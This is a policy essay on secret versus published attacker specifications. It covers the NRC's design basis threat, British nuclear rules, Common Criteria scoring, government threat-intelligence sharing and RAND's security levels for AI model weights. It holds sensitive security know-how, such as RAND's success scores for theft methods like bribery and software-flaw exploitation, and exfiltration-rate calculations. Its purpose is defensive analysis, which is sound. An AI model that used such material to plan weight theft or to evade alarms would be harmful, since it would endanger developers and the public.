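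The NRC replied that the regulation contained all the legal requirements for operators, and that the restricted documents were only guidance on how to meet them. Members of the public had commented on the number of attackers, the explosives and the weapons without seeing the secret figures. The agency also refused to make the documents part of the regulation because it might then have been legally required to publish them. It accepted that it should write an evaluation whenever a change in the threat led it to change the figures, but that evaluation would also be largely secret.

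The distinction between regulation and guidance is legally sound but has little practical effect. Operators choose the size of their guard forces with the restricted figures in mind, and mock attackers carry the weapons that the restricted documents allow. When some commenters said that plants needed protection against larger explosives, the NRC answered that it could not give details and believed its figures were appropriate. The public could not tell whether the commenters wanted more than operators already had to provide. The Committee to Bridge the Gap had petitioned in 2004 for the NRC to assume a stronger attacker. The agency declined to compare the group's requests with the existing requirements in detail, because a comparison could reveal the limits of those requirements.

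The NRC showed drafts of the restricted documents to the Nuclear Energy Institute and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, which had the necessary clearance and which the NRC judged to have a need to know. It said that it had neither received nor considered any private comments on the rule. That may well be true, but the industry had already commented privately on drafts of the 2003 orders, and the rule mostly confirmed those orders.

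Courts have a similar difficulty. In the 2009 case, the challengers could contest the omission of aircraft because it was visible in the published regulation. Someone who suspected that the assumed bomb was too small would have had little evidence to show a judge. In the NRC's own hearings, a party can ask to see safeguards information, and whoever produced it decides whether the party needs it. If NRC staff hold a copy, they decide, and the official presiding over the hearing settles any dispute. Critics who want to see the adversary characteristics documents therefore first have to persuade the staff of the agency that wrote them.

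### Britain and the IAEA

A classified British government document, the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions, describes what attackers might be able to do. Operators of civil nuclear sites use it to write security plans, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation has to approve. The regulator publishes the principles its inspectors use to judge plans, but Britain has no public list of attackers' attributes like the one in the American regulation. Under a 2001 law, people can be imprisoned for up to seven years for disclosing information that might prejudice nuclear security if they intend that result or are reckless about it.

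Both countries' practices fit the International Atomic Energy Agency's advice. The agency recommends that governments decide which security information needs protection, protect the most sensitive information most strictly, and share it only with trustworthy people who need it for their work. Confidentiality is also a fundamental principle of the international convention on protecting nuclear material, as amended in 2005. But governments can choose how much of the description to publish.

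### Why keep it secret

The main argument for secrecy is that a published limit shows attackers what they have to exceed. The NRC's *Proposed Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2005), which records the commissioners' edits to the draft, includes a warning that details such as force size, weapons and bomb sizes could substantially help someone plan an attack. The commissioners weighed this risk against the public's right to comment and decided to describe the types of attack without the quantities.

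Suppose a plant's guards can defeat up to eight attackers, and each person who joins a plot gives the police a 5 per cent chance of discovering it. Plotters who know the limit recruit nine people and have a 63 per cent chance of reaching the plant undetected. Plotters who don't know it might bring six and lose. If they bring 15 to be safe, their chance of reaching the plant undetected falls to 46 per cent. Secrecy therefore helps even if it only makes attackers recruit more people than they need.

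How much secrecy helps depends on what attackers can learn in other ways. They can watch a site or talk to former guards. Public documents give the average size of a guard shift and a rough range for the secret number of attackers in the design basis threat. Someone who has read them still doesn't know the exact number, but can narrow it down much further than the NRC's strict handling rules might suggest.

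Secrecy also lets regulators act quickly, because they can change the restricted documents without the years of notice and comment that a new regulation can take.

### Why publish it

The same freedom lets a regulator weaken the standard without the public noticing. Reporters found out about the commissioners' tied 2009 vote on whether to assume a stronger attacker, but removing one of the attacker's capabilities could attract less attention, because the operators who knew about it would save money and have little reason to object.

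Outsiders find mistakes in the parts they can read. Commenters on the 2005 draft objected to the word "or", whose ambiguity a licensing board had noticed in an earlier case. If a restricted document contains a similar loophole, the operators are the people most likely to spot it, and they may benefit from it. UCS could criticise the June 2026 proposal because the NRC had published the text. If the agency had made plants easier to defend by cutting the number of assumed attackers, which is secret, outsiders could not have criticised the change.

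Publication would also help suppliers, because a company that designs a door or a sensor needs to know which tools the attackers will bring. The NRC acknowledges that having to work on isolated computers is a significant burden for companies designing new reactors with security built in. Its proposal would make the information easier to handle, but a small manufacturer would still have to show a need to know before seeing the figures.

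Outsiders with security clearances can provide some of these checks. GAO's report on the 2003 drafts, for example, described the changes without naming the weapons. The NRC could also announce, each time it revises the restricted documents, whether the assumed attacker has become stronger or weaker. This would tell a potential attacker very little and make it much harder to weaken the assumed attacker without the public noticing.

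### Fields that publish their attackers

Cryptographers settled on the opposite practice. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed the requirements for a good military cipher, one of which was that the system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key should be secret, a rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing a cipher means retraining everyone who uses it.

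Modern ciphers are public, and so are the assumptions about who might attack them. An attacker who knows that a cipher has 128-bit keys and can try a trillion of them a second would still need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one. A shortcut that avoids trying every key is a more realistic danger, and publishing the design lets thousands of experts look for one.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls, also publishes a method for measuring attackers. Independent laboratories look for ways to break a product and score each one for its attack potential, meaning the effort and resources the attack would take. The table applies the general scoring table from version 3.1 of the scheme's evaluation method to an invented example, in which an attacker extracts a secret key from an encrypted storage device.

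| Factor | Range of points | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Between two weeks and a month | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | Design details that the maker shares only among certain teams | 7 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (a month or more, or at least 100 samples) | A few weeks, with a few dozen devices | 4 |
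| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom-built equipment) | Specialised electronics that the attacker can buy | 4 |
| Total | | | 25 |

The laboratory rates a product by the easiest successful attack on it, meaning the one with the lowest score. If no successful attack scores less than 25, the product counts as resistant to attackers with "high" potential, the top level. A lowest score of 20 to 24 means that it resists "moderate" attackers, 14 to 19 "enhanced-basic" ones, and 10 to 13 only "basic" ones. A product with a lowest score below 10 gets no rating.

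The example device gets seven of its points from secrecy. If the design leaked, the score would fall to 18 and the device would drop two levels. If somebody then sold a kit that let a moderately skilled person carry out the attack in a day on a single device, the score might fall to 8 (3 for skill, 1 for access and 4 for equipment). By giving points for secrecy, the Common Criteria depart from a strict reading of Kerckhoffs, under which a secret design would earn nothing. Some credit is reasonable because secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but a leak removes those points from every copy sold.

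Buyers can compare ratings, and manufacturers know what they have to achieve. Attackers learn roughly how much effort it should take to defeat a certified product, but they still have to make that effort.

### When each practice suits

Attackers gain more from knowing the specification of a guard force than that of a cipher. Plotters who know that a plant can defeat eight attackers can bring nine, but codebreakers who know the length of a key are no closer to finding it. Some physical defences resemble ciphers in this respect. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, publishes safe ratings such as TL-30, which means that the safe's door resists skilled testers with ordinary tools for 30 minutes of working time. Burglars who know the rating still need the half hour, and the owner can arrange for guards to arrive sooner. But the rating does not cover cutting torches, so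 burglars can also learn from it which tools to bring.

It also matters whether attackers can practise. Nobody can rehearse an assault on a real nuclear plant, but anyone can buy a smart card and try to break it at home, so its manufacturer should assume that the design will become known.

Secrecy is easier to keep if the defenders are few and vetted. The United States has several dozen licensed nuclear power sites with screened staff, whereas nobody could vet the millions of programmers who use ciphers. By Kerckhoffs's reasoning, though, the nuclear arrangement still has a weakness. A site can change its patrol routes and lock combinations overnight, as an army changes a key. But the assumed attacker is the same for every power plant, and operators would need much longer to hire guards and build barriers against a stronger one. If the restricted figures leaked, every plant would be affected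 at once, so regulators should want sites to have some margin above the specification.

AI developers usually publish the class of attacker they claim to resist and withhold the details. When Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its model weights in May 2025, it said the measures were meant to defend against sophisticated non-state attackers, and RAND has published a scale of such classes. Naming the class helps attackers little, since a foreign intelligence service would try anyway. Developers also have good reason to hide the rules that trigger their alarms, because thieves who knew them could copy data slowly enough to avoid detection. But "sophisticated non-state attackers" is vaguer than the NRC's public regulation, which at least lists vehicles, explosives and inside help, and outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a well-funded criminal gang with a bribed employee. Developers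 could state how many experts, how many months and what inside access they assume, much as the Common Criteria do, without revealing any alarm settings. Cloud companies and chip makers, which help to protect the weights, would then know what kind of attacker to design for. Independent assessors would still have to see the withheld details to judge whether the claim was true.

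## Who holds the threat intelligence and whether operators can see it

An AI developer can't say which attackers it can stop without knowing something about them, such as which groups want its model weights and whether they are more likely to hack in or bribe an employee. Intelligence agencies usually know more about attackers than companies do, but much of what they know is secret. The private companies that run most American power plants, electricity grids and arms factories have the same problem.

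None of the methods avoids this problem, since regulators, risk analysts and game theorists all need facts about attackers.

### Why the information gets stuck

An intelligence agency often learns about a planned attack from an informer or a tapped computer. If it warns the target and the target's defences change, the attackers may guess how the agency found out, and the agency may lose a source that would have revealed the next attack. It can protect the source by telling only people with security clearances, or by removing details from the warning.

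Getting a clearance can take months, and people who have one still cannot share the information freely. A security manager may learn in a closed briefing that a foreign intelligence service is breaking into one brand of firewall, but be unable to tell the engineer who maintains the firewalls, because the engineer has no clearance. The warning can be shared if the classified details are removed, but the engineer would not know what to change if told only that hackers are interested in energy companies.

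Information about computer attacks also goes out of date quickly. Agencies often share indicators, which are signs of an attack such as the address of a server that hackers use. If the hackers stop using each server after ten days, and officials need seven days to approve the release of its address, defenders can use the address for only three days.

Companies have their own reasons to withhold threat information. A company that reports a break-in may give customers evidence to sue it or a regulator evidence to fine it. Competitors may worry that a court will treat sharing threat information as collusion, although the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

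GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2010) found that 98 per cent of the industry representatives it surveyed expected the government to give them timely cyber threat information that they could act on, but only 27 per cent said they were getting it. The survey is old and covered only a few dozen people, but the gap is so wide that a better sample would probably still have shown one.

### Power plants and the electricity grid

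The NRC is the intermediary between the intelligence agencies and the plants. Its staff read classified reports, judge whether they concern nuclear sites, and send operators advisories with instructions that do not reveal the source. On 11 September 2001 it advised every plant to go to its highest level of security. Plants must also have procedures for responding to a warning that a hijacked aircraft may be approaching. Even a few minutes' notice lets operators move staff away from likely points of impact.

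Some plant employees hold clearances, and a company that keeps classified documents needs a separate clearance for its premises. In June 2026 the NRC proposed removing its own requirements for those premises when the requirements duplicate the government's general manual for contractors. Operators also have to report suspicious activity around their plants to the police, the FBI and the NRC.

This arrangement has advantages that other industries lack. There are only a few dozen sites, the NRC licenses all of them, and it can order operators to act on a warning.

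Electricity companies are more numerous, and many are small. The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, which the Department of Energy developed and the industry's own threat-sharing centre manages, brings the companies' data to the secrets. It works as follows:

1. A utility installs a device at the edge of its office network that records the traffic passing in and out.
2. The device sends the data in encrypted form to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.
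3. Analysts with clearances compare the traffic with classified intelligence about foreign hackers.
4. They warn the utility if they find a match, and send the other members an unclassified version.

Engineers at the utility can therefore act on classified intelligence without reading it. Participating companies serve about three quarters of American electricity customers, according to the industry. That figure doesn't measure how many intrusions the classified comparison has caught that the utilities would have missed. The devices monitor office networks rather than the systems that control generators and power lines, though hackers often enter the office network first.

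### Defence contractors and their internet providers

The Department of Defense has a voluntary programme that sends contractors threat reports, analyses malicious files for them, and collects their reports of intrusions. For most of its history, only contractors with clearances could join. A rule that took effect in April 2024 opened it to any contractor whose computers handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. The department estimates that this raised the number of eligible companies from about 12,000 to about 80,000. Small suppliers hold many of the same drawings as large ones and are often easier to hack, so the old rule excluded many of the companies that most needed help.

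In 2011 the department also tested whether secret indicators from the National Security Agency (NSA) would protect contractors better than the information they already had. The NSA gave the indicators to internet providers, which used them to screen the traffic of 17 defence companies. A review by Carnegie Mellon University found that only two of the 52 cases of malicious activity that the pilot detected came from NSA data that the companies did not already have (Nakashima 2012, *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, Washington Post).

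The pilot is the best available test of what secret indicators add, and they added little. But the participating companies had unusually good security teams, and a small supplier would probably have known far fewer of the indicators beforehand. Two detections could also matter a great deal if the intruders were after the design of a new missile.

The Department of Homeland Security took over the approach, and in 2013 President Obama ordered it to offer the service to all critical infrastructure. Under Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, the department gave classified indicators to internet providers that had cleared staff and secure premises. The providers blocked their customers' traffic to the listed addresses and filtered out malicious emails.

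The department's inspector general found in *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) that only 40 infrastructure operators were taking part and another 22 companies had signed agreements to join. He blamed the slow growth on limited outreach and resources. He also found that the department's analysts reviewed indicators by hand, so the indicators varied in quality. Customers don't need clearances because they never see the classified information, but they also learn little about who is attacking them. The service therefore could not help a customer decide whether to spend more on screening its employees.

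### The 2015 Act

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to remove legal risks that discouraged companies from sharing threat information. The Act protects companies that share indicators under it from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims. It exempts the shared information from freedom of information requests and limits how regulators can use it against the company that shared it. The Act also protects companies that monitor their own networks for defence, because this monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping laws.

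The benefit comes from pooling reports. If ten water companies see one odd login each, every one of them may decide it isn't worth investigating, but someone who sees all ten reports can recognise an attack campaign and warn the next target.

The Department of Homeland Security built a free system, Automated Indicator Sharing, to exchange cyber threat indicators between computers. According to its inspector general's *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024), the system shared 93 per cent fewer indicators in 2022 than in 2020, partly because security concerns led a major contributor to stop sending data. The Act's legal protections were in force throughout those years, so they were not enough on their own to sustain sharing through the government's main channel. They may still have helped companies share in other ways, such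 as through industry groups.

The Act had a ten-year limit. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when much of the government was shut down, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended them to 30 September, and a stopgap funding law moved the date to 11 December 2026. The February extension was retroactive to September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so it covered companies that had shared information during the gaps, although they could not have counted on this when deciding whether to share.

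Most members of Congress who have taken a position want a longer extension. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked one because he wants it to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is mainly about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a part of the Department of Homeland Security that shares the initials CISA with the Act. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Gary Peters accused him of confusing the agency with the Act.

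The House added a ten-year extension of the Act to its annual defence bill, which it passed in July 2026. In November, thirty-five business associations asked negotiators to keep the extension, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process of passing government funding, possibly together with the defence bill, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). The Act was then due to expire on 11 December.

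It is unclear how much harm the uncertainty has done. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers from starting. His members had already built their systems and signed their agreements, so they had the least reason to stop.

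Daniel also wants Congress to update the definitions to cover attacks on AI, such as distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. He thinks a lawyer could argue that the current wording covers much of what AI companies need to share, but a company would rather not rely on that argument when deciding whether to tell its competitors about a suspicious customer. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) made a similar point, saying that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools.

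The Act requires agencies to set up procedures for sharing what they know, including classified indicators for people with clearances. The larger problem is that the agencies still decide what to release and when, and making the Act permanent would not change that.

### A specification as a way of sharing

A design basis threat avoids many of these obstacles by turning secret intelligence into requirements that operators can read. Suppose an informer reveals that a terrorist group has trained ten people to use a new cutting explosive. A warning that gave those details might expose the informer. The regulator can instead raise the assumed number of attackers from eight to ten at every plant, add the explosive to their assumed equipment, and make other changes based on other sources. Operators then hire more guards and fit thicker doors. If the attackers hear about the changes, they cannot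 easily tell which report led to them.

Operators learn from a design basis threat what they must protect against, but not how the intelligence was obtained. The engineer who chooses a plant's doors can usually read the detailed figures without a security clearance. Every plant gets the same information at once, and operators cannot ignore it as they could a warning. An adviser who only warned operators about an explosive would have to persuade each of them to pay for doors that withstand it.

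A regulator's policy adjustments to the threat description also help hide the intelligence sources, but they leave operators unable to tell which parts of the description rest on evidence. If the intelligence is wrong, every site's planning will contain the same error.

A specification also cannot warn a plant of an attack planned for a particular day. It is no better for sharing the address of a hacker's server, which would be out of date long before the regulator had finished consulting. The NRC therefore needs its advisories as well, and a government that wrote a specification for another industry would need an equivalent.

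### What exists for AI developers

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to the White House's summary, it made foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority for intelligence collection and directed agencies to give developers the cybersecurity and counterintelligence information they needed to secure their inventions. Biden left office three months later, and the public record does not show how much intelligence developers received as a result.

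In January 2025 CISA published a guide to sharing information about AI incidents voluntarily. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Industries such as banking and electricity already have similar centres, whose members report attacks and receive warnings. The information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, responded with a post titled *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which reflects a reasonable worry that a new body would duplicate its work. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the plan an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

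The government has moved faster on software flaws. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 30 days to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July. AI developers and infrastructure companies report flaws that AI models have found, and engineers from government and industry check the reports, remove duplicates, and decide which flaws to fix first. Gold Eagle then notifies the software makers through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

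The White House has launched Gold Eagle but would not name the companies involved, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Industry associations quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) wrote that the administration had made clear that the programme was "fundamentally at risk" without the 2015 Act.

The same order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using secret tests of their hacking ability, and agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". By late August the NSA had a key role in the testing, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants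 access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

In October President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group of advisers on AI policy led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton wants a process for developers to report incidents and said the force was considering making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. CISA, which runs most of the government's existing exchanges with industry, has no part in the force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

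The table gives the position at the beginning of December 2026.

| Arrangement | What it would pass on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum | Intelligence about hackers and spies, to developers | Signed, with no public results |
| AI-ISAC | Threat warnings, between government and industry | Announced in July 2025 and still under discussion in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws, to the people who can fix them | Running since July 2026 |
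| Voluntary model testing | Access to new models, to the government, with some assessments in return | Under way by August 2026 |
| Incident reporting | Reports of AI incidents, to the government | In design, with recommendations due around February 2027 |

The arrangements that have started mostly deal with flaws in other people's software, or send information from developers to the government. A developer trying to protect its weights would benefit more from the information in the first two rows of the table. For example, if an agency told a developer that a foreign intelligence service had begun recruiting engineers at AI companies through fake job offers, the developer could train its staff to recognise the offers. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued in July for a centre that would combine intelligence on AI threats, but that is only a proposal.

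Some developers may be able to get intelligence by other routes. One with a defence contract could probably join the Defense Department's programme, if it handles the right kind of information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This helps only if one of them has noticed the attack. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested developers' models and reported weaknesses to them. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed two flaws found by the American institute within one business day. These tests don't identify who is trying to break into a developer's systems.

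AI developers and the government have already used something like a design basis threat, though for misuse. The National Nuclear Security Administration wanted Anthropic to detect users trying to build a nuclear weapon, but could not share the classified knowledge needed to tell a dangerous question from a physics student's. It instead wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic staff without security clearances could read, and the company trained a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, to look for them. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught about 95 per cent of the harmful questions in a test and raised no false alarms. The company wrote the test questions itself, so real conversations may be harder to sort.

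Officials could do the same for theft. People who have read the intelligence could describe the skills, tools and inside help that a developer should expect thieves to have, and the developer's engineers could work from that description without clearances. None of the arrangements in the table is designed to produce such a description.

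## Protecting AI model weights with levels matched to attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, is the fullest public description of who might steal model weights. It sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 methods of theft, estimates how well each class could use each method, and sets out five levels of protection to match the classes. RAND (2024) drew on records of real break-ins and interviews with 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. The study covers only theft and copying, not sabotage or misuse by customers.

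### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities. Each one describes the largest operation that belongs in it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools | Professional hackers working alone |
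| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | $10 million | State powers, such as intercepting communications | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

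RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

This is more specific than the public American rule for nuclear plants, which gives neither the number of attackers nor their budget. But a single scale groups very different attackers together. OC3 includes both a disgruntled researcher who cannot hack and a gang of ten professionals, because RAND thinks defending against either costs about the same. The defences only partly overlap, so a company could stop the gang and still lose its weights to the researcher.

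### How likely each method is to work

The 38 methods include exploiting software flaws, bribery, tapping cables, storming the building, and trying to reconstruct a model from its answers without touching the file. RAND scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each point covers a range of 20 percentage points in the chance of success, so 1 means up to 20 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent. The table gives ten of the methods.

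| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick employees into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Find and use a software flaw nobody else knows about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Find a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tamper with AI software that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribe an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Get an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
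| Reach a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Read signals that leak from the hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Storm the building with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Send in an army to seize the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the full table, 10 of the 38 methods score above 1 for amateurs, 15 for lone professionals (OC2), 29 for gangs or insiders (OC3), 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3. Nine methods score above 1 only for states, although RAND gives the number as eight in its text.

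These figures are the chances that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it, and they don't cover how likely an attempt is. RAND does not estimate how many groups want a given company's weights. The scores resemble the conditional risk that nuclear engineers calculate, and they need to be read with the same care because the overall risk rises with the number of attempts. If five groups each independently try something that works 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent.

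The scores are also based on attacks against an average technology company with basic security. A success means only that the thief gets closer to the weights, so a real theft may need several successes in a row.

The scores also reflect judgements about attackers' choices, because RAND asked the experts to consider whether attackers would be willing to use a method, given its cost and risk. A gang's score of 1 for an armed break-in may therefore reflect caution as much as inability, and a more reckless gang could do better than the table suggests.

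The experts mostly agreed about the three weaker classes and disagreed much more about states. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the state attacks they knew about had never become public, so their knowledge is hard to check.

### Five levels of protection

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. A company at any level also needs all the protections of the levels below it.

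| Level | Some of the measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Login with a second factor, access logs, commercial security software | Not specified |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider threat programme, an elite outside team that attacks the defences | 2 |
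| SL4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, encryption while the model is running, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, suppliers limited to the company itself or extremely reliable firms | 8 |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart the attackers matched to its level. The definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system does this. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5.

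Limiting how fast data can leave helps because weights are large files. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need nearly four months to copy a one-terabyte model. But the same connection carries the model's answers to customers. If each conversation produces 200 characters a second, the limit allows about 500 conversations at once, which might be enough for a research group but not for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they did little harm to legitimate use, while others called them damaging and ineffective.

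RAND assigned defences to levels by finding the weakest class of attacker that scores above 1 for each method, then placing the defence against that method at the matching level. It then adjusted the results with the experts. A method that works for a gang 15 per cent of the time therefore needs no defence of its own at SL3, though ten attempts would have an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. Other measures may stop some of those attempts. Still, a regulator who adopted the levels would also be adopting RAND's 20 per cent threshold, and should say whether it is good enough.

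Like nuclear engineers, RAND judges a defence by its weakest path. Excellent network security does not make up for a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. Unlike a design basis threat, the levels are not binding. RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it does not say which models need which level.

### What SL5 would take

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants leading developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March 2026. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, because a company that waits until it needs them will be too late.

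Their main example is a company whose AI systems do most of its AI research. Such a model would earn more by speeding up research inside the company than by serving customers, so the company could afford to cut it off from the internet. The draft includes the following requirements:

- The company keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection.
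- Only tested and digitally signed programs run in an enclave. AI systems can run research experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments.
- A physical limit on the enclave's connection stops anyone sending out the weights even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers travel on encrypted drives.
- The rooms follow American government standards for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against leaked radio signals, double-door entrances and no wireless devices.
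- Two authorised people are always present, and anyone without the highest of five levels of staff clearance needs an escort.

The government standards require a response to alarms within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. Copying a one-terabyte model to a drive at one gigabyte a second would take about 17 minutes, so guards who arrived within five minutes would interrupt the theft. As at a nuclear plant, this works only if an alarm sounds when the theft begins.

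Some requirements depend on other companies. The draft requires AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or tampers with the chip itself. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. New security features take years to develop, so AI developers need to start negotiating with chip makers long before they need the chips.

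The draft identifies three large uncertainties: whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an enemy has poisoned, and whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attacks by a state. If the links cannot be secured, developers may be unable to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites would have to exchange updates on physical drives.

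The draft lists security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors, but notes that this does not mean they endorse all of it. Their involvement should make the requirements more practical, but their employers would have to pay for the measures, which raises the same concern as the nuclear industry's comments on the 2003 design basis threat.

### Stealing the method instead of the model

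A thief with a company's training methods could build new models instead of running one stolen copy. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to these methods, which it calls algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal them. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation, hiring former employees for what they know, and reading over somebody's shoulder.

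The usual defences for weights are less effective at protecting ideas. Researchers remember ideas and can pass them on in a phone call, which locked servers and limits on outgoing data cannot prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their five levels around compartments, so that each person knows only part of the whole.

| Level | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring software on important computers |
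| 2 | Research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal compartments, clear desks, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Compartments separated by encryption, compulsory holidays to expose anomalies, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | No remote work on protected methods, living quarters on site, separate suppliers for separate compartments |

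A company can protect its methods at a lower level than its weights. This makes sense if the methods would soon become public anyway, or if likely thieves lack the computing power to use them, but less sense against a rival state with plenty of chips and engineers. The experts disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Those from conventional computer security doubted that the measures were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states.

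### The attackers that developers name

Anthropic built its original 2023 policy on "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company was supposed to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. The Department of Energy's graded approach works similarly, assuming stronger attackers where a theft would do more damage.

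In an early 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic said it would check whether models at its third safety level were "highly protected against non-state attackers". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic first applied that level to a model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out at the time that the new version no longer required protection against employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. He said that Anthropic called the change minor, but that outsiders could not know how many employees had such access.

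There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because stopping well-placed insiders is very hard and a company that admits it cannot do so is more honest than one that claims it can. The problem is the timing of the change. The NRC's commissioners also weakened their assumed attacker in 2003, but the power companies had no vote in that decision, whereas Anthropic wrote the standard and also had to meet it.

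The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports, and covers the old levels in an appendix. This may give outsiders more to read, but it could also make it easier for the company to change which attackers it promises to stop.

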